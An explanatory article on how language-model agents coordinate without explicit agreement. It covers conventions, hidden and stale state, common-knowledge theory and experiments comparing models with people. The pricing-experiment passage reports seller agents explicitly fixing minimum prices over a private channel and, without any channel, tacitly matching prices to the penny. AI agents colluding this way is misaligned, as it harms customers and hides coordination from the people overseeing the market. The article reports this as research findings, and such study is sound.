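# Tacit coordination among AI agents and the hidden state each acts on

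## What tacit coordination and hidden state mean

Tacit coordination occurs when parties fit their actions together without an explicit agreement. Economists and philosophers first studied it in people, such as drivers who keep to the same side of the road, or friends who lose each other in a crowd and head for the same spot. It is now also studied in AI agents, which are programs built on language models, because several of them often work at the same time on one piece of software or in one market. Each agent acts on its own picture of the work and of its partners. Its hidden state includes the parts of that picture that its partners cannot see or have not checked.

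### Agents and what they know

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop without step-by-step direction. Software around the model, called scaffolding, sends it the instructions and a record of the work so far. The model writes a request, for example to open a file or run a command. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is done or the agent can get no further.

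That record is in the context window, which holds all the text the model can draw on when it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's larger models. The window holds instructions, messages, command output and the contents of files the agent has opened, but not the contents of files it never opened.

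A model also has knowledge from training stored in its weights, the numbers that define the model. Anthropic calls this parametric memory in its teaching material. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so both can write Python and name the capital of France. But the weights don't record that somebody renamed a function ten minutes ago. A copy that has opened the file since then has the new name in its context window, while a copy that opened the file earlier has the old one. Two copies of one model can therefore know different things, where "know" means only that the information is available to the model when it picks its next action.

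Agents also lose information when the context window fills up. At that point Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise the history, then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Any detail the summary leaves out is gone unless the agent looks it up again. Delegation has a similar effect. A lead agent may give a subagent a search that takes tens of thousands of tokens, and Anthropic reports that the subagent often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead then has much less information about the search than the subagent, even if both run on the same model.

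### Conventions and focal points

The standard account of how people coordinate without agreeing comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes its central game. Two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Driving has this structure because left and right are equally good as long as everyone picks the same one. A driver who thinks that an oncoming car will keep right with probability *p* expects a payoff of *p* from keeping right and 1 − *p* from keeping left, so keeping right is better whenever *p* is above one half. The decision therefore depends only on what the driver expects others to do.

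A convention is a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, where another way would have served as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives driving on the right in the United States as an example, and notes that eating and sleeping are not conventions even though everyone does them. A convention tends to sustain itself. If each driver expects the others to keep right, each has a reason to keep right, and doing so confirms the others' expectations. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces this mechanism through Lewis's argument. Lewis's full definition also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of the regularity, everyone knows that everyone knows of it, and so on without end.

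On a first encounter, there is no past behaviour on which to base expectations. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this case with an exercise in which two strangers must meet in New York City without communicating about where. He told the Richmond Fed in an interview that the exercise was designed to find out whether people could coordinate with no communication at all. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students gave the same answer in an informal survey, the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Two people who each picked at random from a thousand places would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting. Grand Central is a focal point, an option that stands out, so that parties who cannot talk each expect the other to choose it. A focal point works only for people who share enough background to find the same option prominent.

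Agents built on the same model share an unusual amount of background and often make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and each could set up a branch, a separate line of work in the version-control program Git. Of the 30 agents, 18 named their branch "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model, so agents that share all three tend to act alike.

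This was a regularity, but nothing in the account suggests that it was a convention, in which each agent chooses the name because it expects the others to choose it. Similar agents can make the same choice without coordinating. Matching helps only when the task rewards it, and here the separate lines of work needed separate names.

### Agreement, silence and secrecy

In explicit coordination, the parties exchange messages and settle who will do what. For example, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental Claude Code feature, off by default, that lets several agents work from a shared task list and message each other. In tacit coordination, the parties don't exchange messages, but each may still watch what the others do and adjust.

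A pricing experiment in Anthropic's 2026 work shows the difference. Three to eight agents played sellers in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same good each post a price and the cheapest wins the customers, so competition should push prices down towards cost. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave the sellers a private channel that outsiders could not read, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the sellers still coordinated tacitly, matching each other's prices to the penny using only a public board of listings.

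Secret messaging and hidden state are easy to confuse because both involve information that someone can't see. A secret message conceals an agreement from outsiders, but the partners know its terms. Hidden state is information that an agent's partners lack, usually without anyone having tried to conceal it. For example, an agent might open a file, form a plan and start work without telling its partners.

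Agents that communicate may still not check what they tell each other. An agent may send a message that its tests pass, and a partner may build on that work without running them. Such a message is a report, and its value depends on whether it is true. A claim, as used here, is a machine-readable notice that an agent has reserved a file or another resource. Software can act on a claim directly, for instance by blocking a second agent from writing to the file.

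### Hidden state and its three forms

Hidden state is whatever an agent acts on that its partners cannot see or have not checked. It can include the agent's goal, what it has read, its plan and the work it has not yet merged into the shared version. The agent may have written this information out in ordinary English in its own text. The phrase has an older, unrelated meaning in neural networks, where it refers to the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

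Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related distinction based on who can change the state. Only the agent itself can directly change its agent-local state, such as its context window and the reasoning in it. Environment state, such as a shared file or a mailbox, can be changed by any agent that can write to it. A file on a shared disk is environment state, but the copy of its text in an agent's context window is local and stays as it was when the agent read the file, even if the file later changes.

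Hidden state comes in three forms:

- **Unshared state** is information that only one agent has. In one of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts that favoured the better one were scattered among the members, so the group could find it only if members spoke up and the others listened.
- **Stale state** was true when the agent read it, but something has changed since. The agent has no sign of the change in its window and will go on acting as before.
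- **Unchecked state** is information that an agent accepts on a partner's word or out of habit. It may well be true. In another of the tests, an agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

These forms of hidden state can overlap. An agent that relies on an hour-old message about a file may hold a belief that is both stale and unchecked. The forms call for different remedies. Agents need to share facts that only one of them knows, refresh old readings, and check reports.

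### A worked example

Yang and colleagues give a small programming example. Agent A has to add a feature to main.py and wants to use a function named f_A from utils.py. Meanwhile, agent B is tidying up utils.py and renames the function func_A. The table adds some details to their example, including that both agents habitually work as though nobody renames shared functions while others are using them.

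| Moment | Agent | Read | Believed | Wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | utils.py, which defines f_A | f_A is available | Nothing yet |
| 2 | B | utils.py and every existing call to f_A | These are all the calls there are | Nothing yet |
| 3 | A | Nothing new; it is planning the feature | f_A will keep its name. **Habit in place of a check:** "nobody renames shared functions" | A draft, in its own context window |
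| 4 | B | Nothing new | The rename is safe. **Habit in place of a check:** anyone using f_A would already have a call in the files | utils.py, with func_A in place of f_A, and all existing calls updated |
| 5 | A | Nothing new | f_A is still available | main.py, which imports f_A |
| 6 | Neither | Nothing | Each task is complete | The combined program fails, because main.py asks for a name that no longer exists |

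Each agent did its own task correctly. B searched for code that the rename would break and updated every call it found, but the search missed A's new call, which was not yet in any file. All three forms of hidden state appear here. A's plan to call f_A was unshared, A's information about utils.py was stale from moment 4 onwards, and the belief that names would not change was unchecked throughout. Separate Git branches would not have kept the program from breaking. Git looks for conflicts by comparing lines of text, and the new line in main.py does not clash with any line that B changed.

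Acting on a value that another agent has changed since it was read is called a stale read, a familiar fault in databases. Yang and colleagues argue that language models make stale reads more likely because a tool call takes milliseconds, while the model may reason for seconds or minutes before it acts, and the files can change several times in between. A could have caught this rename by reopening utils.py just before writing, but would have missed it if B had saved its version a second after A looked. Running the combined program would have exposed the fault regardless of the order of events, but only after both agents had finished.

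The habit was reasonable, because most functions keep their names on most days, and an agent that rechecked every name before every line would get little done. Drivers rely on a convention in much the same way, but the side of the road they drive on does not change while they are thinking, and they can see at once when another driver breaks the rule. An agent gets no such warning when a function is renamed.

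### Larger teams

The number of agents working together has grown quickly. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes 16 agents that shared one codebase and wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026, and that a team of 1,000 reproduced it in 28.7 hours in November. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes another team of more than 1,000 that built a prototype operating system over eight days. Agent use is also growing in ordinary programming, on a smaller scale. By Anthropic's figures, the share of GitHub projects that show activity by coding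 agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

A habit that almost never fails between two agents may fail routinely among a thousand, because each added partner could change something an agent relies on. Suppose each partner independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making such a change while agent A is at work. The risk to A is 0.1 percent with one partner, about 1.5 percent with 15, and about 63 percent with 999 (1 − 0.999⁹⁹⁹). The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and a team can lower it by dividing the work so that agents seldom touch the same files, but failures may still be routine in a large enough team.

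Martin and colleagues write that the first attempts at the Fermat work failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The September team recovered once it moved to a platform that recorded which statements still needed a proof. The team of 1,000 had a shared database, where agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work, and a program checked every proof they submitted.

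Keeping agents consistent in this way adds overhead, which Yang and colleagues say includes the context-window space that status messages take up, extra tool calls and waiting. They also note that agents whose inputs do not overlap run less risk. A team therefore gains nothing by having its agents share all their state, although a large team can lose a great deal if they share none. The practical question is when unverified coordination is enough and when agents must exchange their state.

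## Theory: what agents can know without exchanging state

### Why payoffs do not settle the choice

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no plan for where to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) turns the story into a game in which Liz and Robert each choose one of four floors and succeed if they choose the same one. Each of the four matching pairs of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person can do better by switching alone. All four are equally good, so the payoffs give neither of them a reason to prefer one floor to another.

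Like a driver choosing a side of the road, he has to act on what he expects Liz to do. She is in the same position, so his expectation depends on what he thinks she expects, which depends on what he thinks she thinks he expects, and so on without end.

Lewis argued that nobody has to think this chain through, because a single public fact can generate all of it. Everyone must know the fact, anyone who knows it must be able to infer that the others know it too, and it must lead them all to the same conclusion. They also need reason to think they share background information and standards of reasoning. They would then have reason to hold each further level of expectation if they stopped to consider it. The long record of traffic keeping right is such a fact for American drivers.

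People with no shared history can use a focal point to coordinate. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that language models can often do so too.

### What a convention leaves out

An agent can use a convention to predict what others usually do, but not to learn what a particular partner has read or changed in the last ten minutes. Suppose every agent on a team follows the rule that whoever finds a failing test repairs it. Two agents that find the same failing test will both follow the rule and repair it, perhaps in incompatible ways, because neither knows what the other is working on.

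*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two ways a group can gain common knowledge. One is by belonging to a community. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red light means, and all know that the others know. In a computer system, this corresponds to information that the designers put into every machine before it starts. The other way is by being present together at an event such as a public announcement.

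Agents built on the same model share a good deal of knowledge before they start running. They have to get new information about the work while they are running, usually through messages or files, and Halpern and Moses proved that there are strict limits on what messages can establish.

### Levels of knowledge in a group

Halpern and Moses rank the ways a group can know something. Distributed knowledge is the lowest level, and consists of what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows. The two agents in the renaming example had distributed knowledge that the program would break, since each knew one of the two facts that together implied it. At the next levels, some member knows the fact, then every member knows it, then every member knows that every member knows it, and so on. Common knowledge is the highest level and requires all the others.

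A puzzle about muddy children shows that the higher levels can affect what people do. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either can prove that they are. Both answer no. When he asks again, both answer yes. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and, given the announcement, would have answered yes the first time. Bob reasons the same way about her.

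Each child could see a muddy forehead from the start, so both already knew what their father told them. But Alice didn't know whether her own forehead was muddy, so she could not rule out that Bob saw no mud. The public announcement removed that possibility. If the father had told each child privately, without the other noticing, neither would have learned anything new. For the same reason, a notice on a board that all agents must read can support inferences that identical private messages cannot.

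### The coordinated attack problem

In 1978, the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced a story that is the classic demonstration of the limits of messages. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

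General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, but messages can be lost. This one arrives, so B knows the plan. A can't safely attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. When that arrives, A knows that B knows the plan. But B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so A must acknowledge the acknowledgement. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know that it arrived.

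Any plan that guarantees that both generals attack or neither does must keep both in camp forever, however they exchange messages. Suppose such a plan had them attack after a certain number of messages arrived. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had not. Since the plan never allows one general to attack alone, the other must also attack without that message. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes the message before it, and eventually all of them, so the generals would attack with no communication at all. But they had no prior agreement to attack, so without communication they would not attack.

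Halpern and Moses proved that generals who follow a correct plan have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. They also proved that, where messages can always fail, delivering messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. A few new facts can still become common knowledge. For example, if everyone can see one clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

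Reliable delivery is not enough for common knowledge if there is no limit on how long a message may take. Even a tiny uncertainty about timing is an obstacle. Suppose that every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and that both parties know this. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver cannot tell which delay occurred, so it must allow for that wait, and the sender must then allow for the receiver's. Each further round of "I know that you know" takes another second, so the series never finishes. This problem would not arise if every message took exactly one second, or if the parties shared a clock and the message included its sending time.

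Better reasoning would not help the generals, and a more capable model at each end would face the same limit, because the proofs concern which situations an agent can tell apart given what has reached it. Agents can also face this problem on a network that never loses messages. If the scaffolding delivers a message only after an agent has finished its current step, the agent has to complete that step without it, just as if the message had been lost.

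### The email game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) asked what players should do if they want the best expected payoff rather than a guarantee. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the game, two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose between branches A and B of a restaurant. Their favourite chef is at A with probability 0.51 and at B with probability 0.49. Each friend gets 2 if they meet where he is cooking, and 0 if they meet at the other branch. A friend who goes to a branch alone gets 0 at A and −4 at B.

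Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, she emails Joanna. Their computers then confirm every message automatically, including confirmations, and any message fails with a small probability ε. The reasoning goes up one message at a time:

1. Joanna has received nothing. The chef is more likely to be at A, and in that case Lizzi will go there, since A is never the worse choice for her. By going to B, Joanna would risk losing 4 for a smaller chance of gaining 2, so she goes to A.
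2. Lizzi knows that the chef is at B and has emailed Joanna, but has no confirmation. Either her message failed, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that her own message failed is therefore 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half. If it did, Joanna is on her way to A. Lizzi's expected payoff from B is below ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1, whereas A pays at least 0. She goes to A.
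3. Joanna has received one message, and her computer's confirmation has gone unanswered. Her position is the same as Lizzi's was in step 2, with the same odds, and she too goes to A.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. Whoever is waiting for a reply finds it slightly more likely than not that the other never received the last message. Even after 17 messages are delivered, both go to A, as they would have with none.

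### Why approximate agreement is often enough

Few people would behave like this. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017), Lederman imagines the generals explaining to their queen that 17 messages had not been enough, and cites laboratory studies in which many people do act after a handful. He attributes this mismatch to the models' assumption that the players have common belief in each other's rationality. He proves that if this belief runs only to some finite depth, however great, two rational generals can attack without common belief that they will. *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* (2008) likewise traces Rubinstein's result to a simplifying assumption that the email game does not need. It is hard to see why AI agents would satisfy the common-belief assumption either, since an agent has little reason to be certain that its partner is working through an endless induction.

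This objection does not affect the attack theorem, because the theorem's proof makes no assumption about rationality. Halpern and Moses point out, however, that generals who don't require certainty can have a plan under which, if one attacks, the other very probably will too. For example, A could send three messengers by separate routes and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if any of them arrives. If each messenger fails independently one time in ten, A attacks alone on one night in a thousand. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, accordingly describe common knowledge as necessary for perfect coordination.

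How much confidence an agent needs depends on the stakes. If acting together gains *G*, acting alone loses *L* and holding back neither gains nor loses anything, then acting is worthwhile once the chance that the partner will act exceeds *L*/(*L* + *G*). For the friends considering branch B, this threshold is 4/6, or two thirds. Game theorists have a matching substitute for common knowledge called common *p*-belief, in which everyone believes a fact with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on.

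A single announcement to both agents can give them the required confidence even where a long chain of confirmations fails. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players equally, and shows that they can coordinate on the riskier, better option if messages fail rarely enough. In the restaurant story, suppose a third party emails both friends when the chef is at B, and each email independently fails with probability ε. A friend who gets the email and expects the other to go to B if hers arrives has an expected payoff of 2(1 − ε) − 4ε from going there, which is positive whenever ε is below one third.

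### Meeting a partner for the first time

Agents from different developers may have to work together with no shared history. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied how separately trained agents can coordinate with a new partner when they have no time to learn its habits. In their simplest case, two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both score if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9. The levers have no labels, so nothing distinguishes the nine.

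An agent choosing a 1.0 lever must pick from nine. If its partner does the same, they match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they always match and get 0.9. The 0.9 lever is the best choice despite its lower payoff because it is the only one that both can single out.

This works only if the partner reasons the same way, but the agent doesn't need to be very confident that it will. Suppose the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random from the other nine. The expected payoff is then 0.9*q* for the 0.9 lever and (1 − *q*)/9 for any other, so the 0.9 lever is better once *q* exceeds about 0.11.

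Self-play, a standard training method in which an agent practises with itself, leads to the opposite choice. Hu and colleagues found that self-play agents settled on one of the 1.0 levers and scored 1.0 in training, but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs, which had settled on different levers. They proposed other-play, which shuffles the levers separately for each agent during training, so that a habit such as pulling the third lever doesn't help agents coordinate. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever and still scored 0.9 with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best rule that separate designers could all adopt, although *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal and restates the problem more exactly.

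Schelling's focal points depend on names and associations that both parties recognise, which the lever game removes. Language models have many of these, but they may not use them well. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that frontier models failed to coordinate in minimal games of this kind.

### How often agents collide

Agents dividing up work need to choose different tasks. A rule that picks out one task is harmful here, because every agent that follows it chooses the same one. If the agents can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, they can do little better than choose at random.

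In *AgentRoom*, a system in which coding agents share a workspace, Cho and Lee (2026) give the chance that at least two of *N* agents pick the same file from *K* candidates as 1 − ∏(1 − *k*/*K*), where *k* runs from 0 to *N* − 1. The product is the chance that every agent picks a different file. The first agent can take any file, the second must avoid one, the third two, and so on.

With two agents and five files, the chance of a collision is 1 − 4/5 = 0.20. With four agents and the same five files, it is 1 − (4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5) = 0.808. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the risk, even though there is still a file for each agent. Four agents would need about 60 files to bring the risk below 10 percent.

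Cho and Lee treat the formula as a lower bound, since agents with the same task tend to favour the same files. If two agents both choose the same favourite half the time and otherwise pick evenly among the other four files, they collide with probability 0.31 instead of 0.20. Agents built on the same model may be more alike than that. In Anthropic's branch-naming experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, so two agents drawn at random had at least a 0.35 probability of having chosen the same one.

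### When a reading goes stale

An agent that is the only one editing a file can still act on old information about the files it depends on. Suppose the other agents together change one of those files *r* times a minute on average, at random moments, and the agent acts *T* minutes after reading it. The chance that nobody changes the file in that time is exp(−*rT*), so the chance that the agent's information is out of date is 1 − exp(−*rT*).

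If each partner changes the file once every 100 minutes on average and the agent thinks for four minutes, the agent's reading goes stale about 4 percent of the time with one partner (*r* = 0.01) and about 45 percent of the time with 15 partners (*r* = 0.15).

Let *c* be the time it takes to reread the file just before acting, and *L* the extra time lost by discovering a change after acting instead of before. If the agent can act the instant it has checked, the check saves *L* × (1 − exp(−*rT*)) on average, and is worth making when that exceeds *c*. This happens when the thinking time *T* exceeds −ln(1 − *c*/*L*)/*r*, or roughly *c*/(*rL*) when *c* is much smaller than *L*. If a check takes half a minute and a late discovery wastes 30 minutes, the agent with one partner should check if it has been thinking for more than about 1.7 minutes, and the agent with 15 partners if it has been thinking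 for more than about seven seconds. When *c* is greater than *L*, a check is never worthwhile, and the agent does better to act and repair any damage.

Real changes tend to come in bursts with longer quiet periods between them, rather than at a steady random rate, so a reading taken at a random moment would stay fresh for longer than the formula predicts. But agents working on related tasks may all be busy during the same burst, when readings go stale sooner than the formula predicts.

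### The gap between checking and acting

There is always a gap between an agent's check and its write, because the model has to generate its edit after reading the file. If the gap lasts *g* minutes, the remaining risk is 1 − exp(−*rg*), and the check is worth making only when *L* × (exp(−*rg*) − exp(−*rT*)) exceeds *c*. With 15 partners and a gap of ten seconds, checking cuts the risk from 45 percent to about 2.5 percent, which still means about 25 failures in every thousand writes. A second check doesn't help, because another gap follows it.

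Agents that check a file's version before writing can still cause a lost update, in which one agent's change silently overwrites another's. Suppose agents A and B both read version 7 of a file and prepare different edits. Each then checks that the file is still at version 7, and both checks are correct. A writes its edit, then B erases that edit by writing a whole file based on version 7.

The remedy is to make the check part of the write. Each agent sends its edit with the version number it started from. The program that stores the file compares that number with the current one and saves the edit if they match, allowing no other write in between. A's edit arrives first and becomes version 8. B's edit still carries the number 7, so the program rejects it, and B must read the file again. A claim can work the same way. In Cho and Lee's system, the software checks that a file is free and reserves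 it in one step.

The coordinated attack theorem does not rule this out, because the agents don't need to act simultaneously or have common knowledge. A single program puts the writes in order, and an agent that gets no reply can check whether its edit was applied.

The protection covers only what the condition checks. In the renaming example, A wrote to main.py, which nobody else had touched, so a check on that file's version would have passed and the program would still have broken. Catching the fault would have required making A's write depend on the version of utils.py as well, which means keeping a record of what A had read. The agents would also have to use the mechanism every time. Cho and Lee's claims are advisory, so an agent can still write to a file without claiming it. Their system merges simultaneous edits without losing any text, but two incompatible versions of a function can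 both survive the merge and stop the program from compiling.

Theory can establish which guarantees are impossible and when a check is worth making. Experiments and records of agents at work are needed to measure *r*, *T*, *c* and *L* for a working team and to find out how often agents make the same choice without being told to.

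## Experiments in which agents must match or avoid each other without messages

### Measuring a match

A simple test of tacit coordination is to show people a list and ask each to try to choose the same item as a stranger. Economists ran this test in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with around 50 participants and a set of 14 questions for each city. The options in one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Aharon and colleagues put the same questions to more than 20 language models.

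Each question comes with one of three instructions. Under "pick", the player chooses any option. Under "guess", the player predicts which option a partner will choose. Under "coordinate", both players are told that they score only if they choose the same option. Agreement under "pick" comes only from similar tastes or habits, so any extra agreement under "coordinate" comes from trying to match.

The coordination index is the probability that two players drawn at random made the same choice. If *n* players choose among several options and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). For example, if ten players choose among five times, and six choose Saturday night, two Friday lunchtime, one Monday morning and one Sunday night, the index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9), or about 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options gives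 a normalised index of 1.78. The normalised index would average 1 if the players chose at random and would be 5 if they all agreed.

### Where models match as well as people

Aharon and colleagues asked each model every question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. Their main comparison pools seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. The pooled models agreed more than people did under the "pick" instruction. Under the other two instructions, they did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

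The table gives average normalised scores for people and for two of the families taken separately.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models agree more within a family than across families, which is why the Llama models did better than people in Nottingham here, while the mixed pool did worse. The comparison also favours the models because their answers come from repeated runs of a few systems, while the human answers come from separate people.

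The instruction to coordinate raised people's score much more than the models'. People gained 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while the Llama models gained 0.22 and 0.29 and the Qwen models 0.15 in each city. Most of the models' agreement was already present without the instruction.

Two examples show why the Nottingham set was harder. When asked to choose the same option from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. Models tended to choose whichever option came first, which does not help them match when partners may see the list in different orders. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

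Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B has three reasoning settings, and at the higher ones it often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. A cultural prompt worked better, telling the model that it was from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner was a person from the same city. With this prompt, the mixed pool matched or beat the human scores in both cities. On the question about times of the week, models chose Saturday night almost every time, as most people had. However, the prompt both added a shared city and described the partner as a person, while the ordinary instructions described the partner as another language model.

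Models that match each other may still fail to match people. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, models settled on Ontario, the only Canadian option. This brought their score under "coordinate" to 2.86, close to the human score of 2.88, but a model choosing Ontario would not match a person choosing Florida. Aharon and colleagues also mixed human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B. Under "coordinate", the mixed group scored lower than the human-only group, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the gaps shrank to 0.09 and 0.49.

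### Matching when interests differ

The same study used the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players sit at different squares of a 9 × 9 board that holds several discs, each with a value. Each player secretly assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they named receives its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of that value. Each player would like more discs, but if both claim everything, they both lose on every disc.

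A natural rule on this board is to give each disc to the nearer player. GPT-oss-120B, playing against the recorded choices of students, behaved much like a program that follows this rule. Together, the model and the students earned about 61 points over the set of games, compared with 51 when both sides were students and −42 when both were greedy programs. The smaller GPT-oss-20B did worse than the students, with a joint total of about 47 when it played the blue side. More reasoning again made no reliable difference.

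### A signal with no agreed meaning

The games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* offer less help. In one of them, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without penalty, but the players have not agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair is certain to finish with 5. Either player can instead end the game for a small reward.

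If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability *p*, signalling earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average. This beats removing the wall only when *p* is above 0.75. A new partner has no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog", so the sensible choice is to remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that the choice of code was arbitrary, then settled on "on means cat" as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on means dog" as the natural convention. When each model played with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and failed in 53 percent of games, while GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and failed in 9 percent.

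Telling a model that its partner was a copy made performance worse. GPT-5.2 had been removing the wall about three quarters of the time, but this fell to about 5 percent. Instead, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

More reasoning had mixed effects. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting and removed it 74 percent of the time at its highest, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6 to 11 percent. GPT-5 mini scored lower with more reasoning because it more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option.

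These failures are compatible with the good scores in Amsterdam, where both players see the same options and do the same job, so a shared habit is enough. In the light game, Alice has to encode a fact and Bob has to decode it, so their habits must fit together. The light game's scoring is also harsher. Two players who agree 60 percent of the time would have a normalised index of 3 on a five-option question, well above the human averages, but in the light game they would earn 2 points, less than the 5 they could get for certain.

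Labels can still help players coordinate in a game of this kind. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* also had models write programs that played both roles, then paired programs from different models. In a card game with two equally good codes, the players had to link two letters to two numbers. Nearly every program paired them in order, and the average score was 9.53 out of 10, compared with 8 for playing safe. In the light game, programs that tried to use order differed on which state came first. Some put "on" first and paired it with the cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired "off" with the cat. Programs from different models averaged −0.51 in that game.

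A short instruction agreed in advance removed most of these failures. It told agents to avoid any code that could be swapped for an equivalent one, and any division of roles that would work just as well reversed. In a small test with four newer or comparable models, every pairing with this instruction removed the wall and scored 5. *Great Minds Think Alike* takes a related approach, giving agents that plan household tasks written rules for situations in which they tend to clash. Each agent looks up the rules that fit what it can see. The teams did better than the baselines without sending messages during the task.

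### Holding still

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared people and language models in a game of up to 15 rounds for groups of 2 to 17. In each round, every player submits a number without seeing the others' numbers, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games also by how much.

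The difficulty is deciding who should make the correction. Suppose three players learn that their total is 30 too low. If each adds 30, the total becomes 60 too high. They could add 10 each, or one player could add 30 while the others change nothing.

People tended to correct by too little and models by too much. After an error of 30, human groups changed by about 23 on average, while model groups changed by about 42, overshot the target and had to reverse direction. People also changed their numbers less as they approached the target. In the games that gave the size of the error, 4 percent of people in groups of two or three kept the same number for the entire game, as did 12 percent in groups of four to seven and 19 percent in groups of ten or more. No model player did this. The people who kept their number fixed gave the others fewer changes to adjust to.

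In groups of two or three that learned only the direction of the error, the models were faster than people, taking between 6.7 and 9.0 rounds on average compared with 9.3. When players also learned the size of the error, people took 4.3 rounds and the models took between 5.0 and 11.3. People also improved over successive games, but most of the models did not, even though their context windows still contained the results of earlier games.

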